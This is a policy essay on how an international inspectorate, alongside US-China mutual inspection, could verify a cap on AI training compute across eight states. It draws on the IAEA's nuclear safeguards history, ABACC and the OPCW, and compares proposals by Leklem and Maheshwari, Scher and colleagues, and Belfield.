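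None of these designs has been tested against a government that owns the building, controls the staff and has years to look for a weakness. Nobody has shown that monitors that work on one rack will work across hundreds of thousands of chips. Nobody has built a neutral data centre that two rivals trust, let alone eight. The team attacking Lucid's test site publishes its results, including the failures. If other projects did the same, a new partner could study those attacks before deciding how much of the hardware to examine itself.

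## The case for an international inspectorate

Whatever devices governments put in data centres, people still have to visit the sites, investigate odd readings and write reports. Eight governments could each employ their own inspectors or share one staff. The closest precedent for moving to a shared staff comes from nuclear energy. In the 1960s the United States stopped inspecting many of the reactors it had supplied abroad and handed the work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

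### How Washington gave up its inspections

From the mid-1950s the United States supplied reactors and fuel under bilateral agreements. Each buyer promised to use them only for peaceful purposes and to let American inspectors check. The United States expected the IAEA to take over inspections, but the agency had no inspection rules when it opened in 1957. According to David Fischer's history of the IAEA, its members did not approve the first set until January 1961, and those rules covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat.

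Japan had asked for the transfer in 1958, before those rules existed. Japan, the United States and the IAEA signed an agreement in September 1963. The text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963), set out how the transfer would work:

1. The IAEA kept a list of the reactors, fuel and other items that the United States had sent to Japan. Washington suspended its own inspection rights over everything on the list.
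2. When a new item arrived, the two governments jointly told the IAEA what it was and who had received it, normally within two weeks. The item joined the list unless the agency objected within 30 days.
3. Japan reported any plutonium its reactors produced, and the IAEA added that too.
4. The agency reviewed reactor designs, received regular reports and sent inspectors, all at its own expense.
5. If the agency's board found a violation and Japan did not correct it, the board could stop the agency's help and ask the United States to demand its equipment back.

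The agreement ran for four years and any party could end it with six months' notice, so the United States could have taken the job back. The United States also agreed not to use any plutonium Japan sent it from the listed reactors for military purposes, and to let IAEA inspectors check.

The agreement covered two large reactors, 11 smaller ones and test facilities. Britain did the same for its exports to Japan ("The World and Japan" Database, 1967). The United States and six other countries amended their agreements in 1964 to allow transfers, according to testimony at a 1965 congressional hearing. By mid-1970 the IAEA's board had approved inspection agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors. Some of these were not transfers, because the total includes projects for which the IAEA itself had supplied the material. At the end of 1974 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements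 with 29 countries, according to GAO (1975), the auditing arm of Congress.

Most buyers accepted IAEA inspection only under pressure. Fischer reports that every American partner except Japan objected strenuously. They were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, whereas an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. He recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that many governments found the idea of unknown foreigners in their most advanced plants "little short of outrageous". The partners gave way because many of their agreements were due for amendment and they still needed American supplies.

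The main gain for Washington was a common standard. The United States had tried for years to get other Western suppliers to demand the same checks, since a country that was alone in insisting on strict terms could lose customers. The Soviet Union opposed IAEA inspections until 1963, then began to support them, mostly because it worried about West Germany's growing nuclear industry.

The United States could transfer its checks on chip exports in the same way. The Emirates would deal with one set of inspectors, and China would get findings from a body it helped to run. Washington has the most leverage just before a buyer's permission expires, as G42's does in April 2027. But the Emirates might prefer familiar American officers to new inspectors, as most nuclear buyers did, and Washington could no longer change its terms at will.

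The nuclear transfer also had a damaging exception. In 1958 the United States let EURATOM, the Western European nuclear community, inspect its own members, which kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. The Soviet Union therefore could not learn about West Germany, the country it distrusted most, through the agency. Fischer thinks this removed the Soviet incentive to help build the IAEA's system. If Washington exempted Britain and Japan from an AI inspectorate, China would probably lose interest for the same reason.

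Some Americans doubted that the IAEA was as good as their own inspectors. In one review, GAO suggested that a congressional committee ask for an intelligence briefing on the question, because officials had declined to brief its auditors. Congress has still relied on the agency. Since 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), American law has required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material before they can sign a cooperation agreement.

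### From two neighbours to four parties

Argentina and Brazil began with mutual inspection and then brought in the IAEA. In the 1970s and 1980s both built uranium enrichment plants that no outsider inspected, and both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). After military rule ended, their presidents invited each other to visit the plants. In July 1991 the two countries banned nuclear explosives on their territory and created a joint agency, ABACC, to verify the ban. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, but during inspections they work for ABACC, under common rules and a small secretariat in Rio de Janeiro.

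Five months later the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement. It took effect for Brazil on 4 March 1994, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership* (2021). The IAEA uses ABACC's work but has to reach its own conclusions. This gave other governments some protection if the two neighbours overlooked each other's violations.

Running two inspectorates can waste a lot of effort. After EURATOM's members accepted IAEA inspections in the 1970s, each agency insisted on having its own inspector present at every task. By the early 1990s, one fuel plant in the European Union was receiving at least three times as much inspection as a similar plant in Japan. In 1992 the agencies adopted a "one job, one person" rule, which let a single inspector act for both.

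ABACC's example suggests that the United States and China could start with two-party inspection and add an inspectorate later without starting again. But the comparison makes this look easier than it would be, because by 1991 Argentina and Brazil were no longer serious rivals and neither had a weapon to give up. Their early choices also lasted. As of May 2024, Brazil had not signed the Additional Protocol, the 1997 agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

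### What one body could do

In 1998 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave two main reasons why states act through formal organisations when they could deal with one another directly. An organisation centralises work, so members share one staff and one set of procedures. It also has some independence, so a state may accept from it what it would refuse from another government. One of their examples is a poor country that would prefer a loan from an international bank to aid from its former colonial ruler. Similarly, an Indian government might find it easier to admit an international inspector than a Chinese one.

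A single inspectorate would need fewer inspectors than a system in which the eight states, with 220 data centres between them, all inspected one another. Suppose a visit takes five inspectors ten days, and each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field. An inspectorate would need 110 inspectors to visit every site once a year. If each state visited every site in the other seven once a year, the states would need 770 inspectors in total. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100 inspectors, according to Leklem and Maheshwari. Its whole budget has recently been around €80 million a year, and the IAEA has spent roughly twice that on safeguards, its name for inspections and related checks.

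New members would also have less to negotiate. After the NPT took effect in 1970, a committee of 48 states spent eight months writing a standard outline for inspection agreements. Within four months of the outline's completion, the IAEA was negotiating with 29 governments at once, none of which had to negotiate with the others.

A neutral finding is harder to reject as political, and the best evidence for this is the IAEA's action against Iraq in 1991. Inspectors found a large secret weapons programme there after the Gulf War. Seventeen states, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, sponsored the resolution declaring that Iraq had broken its agreement. Only Iraq voted against it. A purely American accusation would hardly have won Soviet and Chinese support.

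An inspectorate's neutrality has less effect on a great power that has already made up its mind. In March 2003, two weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, the IAEA's head reported that three months of inspections had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme there.

An inspectorate would give weaker states less evidence than its supporters sometimes suggest. The 1963 agreement barred the IAEA from giving any state what it learned in Japan without Japan's consent. The agency sends its members a yearly report on its results and problems, and this report has often leaked. In an AI version, the Emirates might learn that Chinese sites had passed but would not see the chip records behind that result. Even so, this is more than a state without satellites or spies could find out alone, and a seat on the board would give it a vote when inspectors found something wrong.

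An inspectorate would be weakest at finding undeclared sites. The IAEA visited Iraq's declared reactors twice a year before the 1991 Gulf War and correctly found that no significant amount of declared material was missing, but Iraq's secret programme used none of that material. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's head, concluded that the agency could find hidden sites only if governments shared intelligence, inspectors had a right to enter suspect places at short notice, and the Security Council backed them.

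An AI inspectorate would face the same conditions, and most of the useful intelligence would come from the United States or China. Each might pass on evidence about the other's partners and withhold evidence about its own. But India and Japan have their own satellites, and the inspectorate's staff could check some tips themselves using commercial images.

### Objections and replies

The most common worry, that inspectors would steal secrets, has some basis. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN commission searching for Iraq's weapons to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. That commission had borrowed many of its experts from national governments. The IAEA's board had ruled out such loans in the early 1960s by requiring every inspector to be a full-time official of the agency. A state can also refuse any inspector by name. If the 110 AI inspectors came equally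 from the eight states, a host that excluded its own nationals and those of two rivals would still leave about 70.

Some of the IAEA's other early protections would be dangerous to copy. Inspectors had to give a week's notice of a routine visit, and the host chose their route. An AI company could delete a lot of evidence in a week unless its records were already tamper-proof. It would be better to limit what inspectors take away, for example by having the inspectorate run the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. They suggest that an international institution could control such a centre, and that having several in different countries would stop any one host from threatening to close it.

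Governments may also try to put friendly people in charge, or remove unfriendly ones. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, a year into his second term. Member states voted him out, and an international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The organisation survived, but its next leaders knew they could be dismissed too.

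Inspectors themselves are easier to protect from politics. Fischer writes that the IAEA's board has always accepted the director-general's choice of inspectors, although members have often complained that too few come from developing countries. An AI treaty could require both American and Chinese agreement to appoint the inspectorate's head, and a large majority to dismiss them. This would probably produce cautious leaders, but that is a reasonable tradeoff.

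Slow rule-making is a more serious problem. The IAEA did not extend its first rules from small reactors to fuel factories until 1968, and it took six years after the discovery in Iraq to agree the Additional Protocol. Leklem and Maheshwari point out that the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have changed little, whereas AI changes every 6 to 24 months. The treaty could fix the cap and the right of entry, and let technical staff revise counting methods and lists of approved equipment. But states might not agree to leave these revisions to the staff. Under the 1963 agreement, new IAEA procedures applied in Japan only if all three parties accepted them, and a similar rule among fifteen AI states would give each a veto.

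Inspectors earn far less than senior engineers at AI companies, but the gap would be cheap to close. Paying each of the 110 inspectors $1 million would cost $110 million a year, little more than 1% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Governments may still resist, because their own officials would earn much less. The OPCW also makes most staff leave after seven years, which Leklem and Maheshwari blame for a loss of expertise. An AI inspectorate would do better to let people stay and, for a year or two after they leave, bar them from joining any company they had inspected.

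The sovereignty objection is the hardest to answer, because the great powers have exempted themselves in the past. The NPT counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1967. All other members must open all their nuclear material to inspection. India has always called this discriminatory and has never joined. Its refusal mattered, because the IAEA inspected some Indian plants but not those that produced the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974, according to *IAEA and International Safeguards*. The United States eventually agreed to nuclear cooperation with India without requiring it to sign the NPT or accept full inspections (Akiyama 2017).

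The nuclear powers did offer some inspections voluntarily. According to the preamble to the American agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the purpose was to show other states that they would not be at a commercial disadvantage. There have been few inspections, and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says the IAEA has inspected twelve NRC-licensed facilities since 1980. The IAEA chose none in the early 1990s because it was short of money. Hiroshima for Peace finds that IAEA inspections are more limited in China and Russia than in the United States, Britain and France.

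An AI cap could avoid part of this problem because the same limit could apply to everyone. The United States and China would also have a stronger practical reason to accept inspection, because inspections that left them out would miss most of what the treaty was meant to control.

### Three designs for an AI organisation

Leklem and Maheshwari advise against making the IAEA the inspectorate and propose a new organisation. It would mainly monitor electricity use, chip exports, cloud activity and any data companies volunteered, and would do so continuously. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites after a member's request or an unusual reading. Leklem and Maheshwari would model the organisation's work with industry on the OPCW's, and its monitoring on that of the nuclear test ban organisation, which has a network of 337 facilities for detecting explosions.

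The third layer of their design would send inspectors automatically after a sufficiently unusual reading, because states rarely use their right to demand an inspection. They are reluctant to make a formal accusation, especially against a country with a powerful ally. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional bodies are responsible for nine of the 13 kinds of challenge inspection in the Uppsala data, although this figure counts treaty provisions, not actual inspections. The OPCW has had the right to make challenge inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. Automatic inspections might fix this, but someone would still have to set the threshold, and members would dispute any threshold that led to an inspection of their own sites.

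Scher and colleagues would give the two powers much more control. A council of the United States and China would govern the agreement, and each power would run its own verification alongside a technical body that coordinated the checks. They argue that the rules can be updated faster to keep up with AI if fewer states have to approve each change. This addresses the objection about slowness but strengthens the one about sovereignty.

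In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would share the benefits of AI and check safety standards. It would grow in stages, starting with cooperation among national AI safety institutes and ending with trial inspections of data centres. He notes that the IAEA also started small and now includes 178 of the 193 members of the United Nations. He rejects the objection that software is too intangible to inspect, because a large training run needs costly equipment and a lot of power, and AI chips have far fewer manufacturers than the nuclear equipment on export control lists.

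| Design | Who inspects | What leads to a visit | Why other states would join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leklem and Maheshwari | Staff of a new organisation | Routine, request or automatic trigger | Left open |
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body, plus American and Chinese verifiers | Continuing access to monitored sites | Security, access to computing, fear of sanctions |
| Belfield | Agency auditors, after a long build-up | Remote monitoring first, site audits later | Access to advanced chips |

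Belfield would bar states without an approved system for regulating AI from importing advanced chips. This incentive has the best record, since it is close to the American nuclear law of 1978. It would persuade the Emirates more easily than China, which is trying to stop depending on those chips. He also proposes an American-led project to build frontier AI with allies, whose last stage would be agreements with adversaries. Beijing would have trouble accepting an inspectorate that grew out of a rival project. Leklem and Maheshwari's design is the fairest on paper, but they deliberately leave aside whether Washington and Beijing would agree to it.

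### Two powers inspect each other, and an inspectorate covers the rest

A mixed design would combine the parts of these proposals that each group of states is most likely to accept. The United States and China would inspect each other with their own officers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, and an international inspectorate would inspect all other states.

In the eight-state example, China would visit the 60 American sites, the United States would visit the 40 Chinese sites, and the inspectorate would visit the other 120. The total would be 220 visits a year, the same as with a single inspectorate and 120 fewer than with the two powers as hubs. The system would have seven links, one between the two powers and one from the inspectorate to each of the other six states. A ninth state with 20 sites would add one link and 20 visits. The inspectorate could start small because it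 would need only about 60 inspectors.

The division suits each kind of inspector's strengths. Chennery and colleagues find that party-on-party inspections tend to examine particular items closely, while institutional inspectors have access to wider areas. Close examination suits a few enormous campuses in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Under the INF Treaty, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Resident teams could similarly watch chips entering and leaving the largest data centres. The inspectorate's wider access would help it search countries where nobody expects a frontier training run but someone might hide one.

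American companies' sites abroad would need a special rule. If an American developer moved its training from Texas to Abu Dhabi, Chinese officers would lose the right to inspect it and only the inspectorate could check, which China would be unlikely to accept. A Chinese officer could join the inspectorate's team wherever the main user was American, and an American officer could join wherever the main user was Chinese. If ten of the UAE's 20 sites worked for American developers, ten of the inspectorate's visits there would include a Chinese officer. The total would stay at 220, but the UAE would have to consent to this.

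The two powers would also need to trust reports that neither had written. Washington would worry that the inspectorate had missed a hidden Chinese-run site in Malaysia, and Beijing that it had been too lenient with Britain. Each could have the right to demand extra visits. If each could demand five a year, this would add up to ten visits, though the inspectorate would need some spare staff to make them at short notice.

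### Would the other six accept it?

All eight states would follow the same rule, but different inspectors would check them. International officials would enter Indian data centres, while nobody from India or the inspectorate would enter an American or Chinese one. The other six states would have to assume that the US and China would report each other's violations. If both secretly wanted a larger training run, they could agree not to report it, and the others would find out too late.

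Washington and Beijing could reduce this fear by letting the inspectorate visit a random 15% of their sites, which would add only 15 visits, for a total of 235. A single illegal site would probably escape inspection, as it would under the CFE quotas, but if the two powers were breaking the cap together at a tenth of their sites, the inspectorate would have an 82% chance of visiting at least one of them. The visits would also show that the two powers had accepted the same kind of inspector as everyone else. Alternatively, an inspectorate official could join each bilateral team as an observer, which would add no visits but would give both powers an outside witness to their disputes.

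The other six would also want to know what happens if the two powers fall out. If their inspections of each other lapsed, as New START's did, the inspectorate could end up inspecting India and Japan while nobody checked the United States or China. Under the 1963 agreement, Washington's rights came back into force if IAEA inspection lapsed. An AI treaty could do the reverse, with the inspectorate taking over visits if either power refused the other's inspectors for, say, three months. A government that could not be seen to admit its rival's inspectors might still admit neutral staff. If it refused them too, the other states could suspend their own obligations.

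Britain and France would probably accept these terms, since they are close to Washington and have long lived with two classes of nuclear state. Japan might also accept, but its record suggests that it would insist on equal treatment with other American allies. It delayed ratifying the NPT until the IAEA had promised it almost the same terms as EURATOM, and Fischer calls the official claim that the reasons for these terms were purely technical "a convenient fiction". The Gulf states need American chips and might prefer a few international officials to permanent teams from both powers.

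India would be the hardest to persuade. It rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divided countries by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and a division by which countries had large AI companies in 2026 would look very similar. The 15 visits would help, and so would a permanent seat on the inspectorate's board. India would probably also ask for a date on which the separate US–China arrangement would end and the inspectorate would cover all eight states. This would require no extra visits, since the total would return to 220, but the United States and China would have to stop using their own inspectors to check each other. Washington gave up its own inspectors in Japan because it trusted Japan, and neither power is likely to promise as much to the other. They could more easily agree to review the arrangement every five years, and India would then have to decide whether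 to join on those terms.
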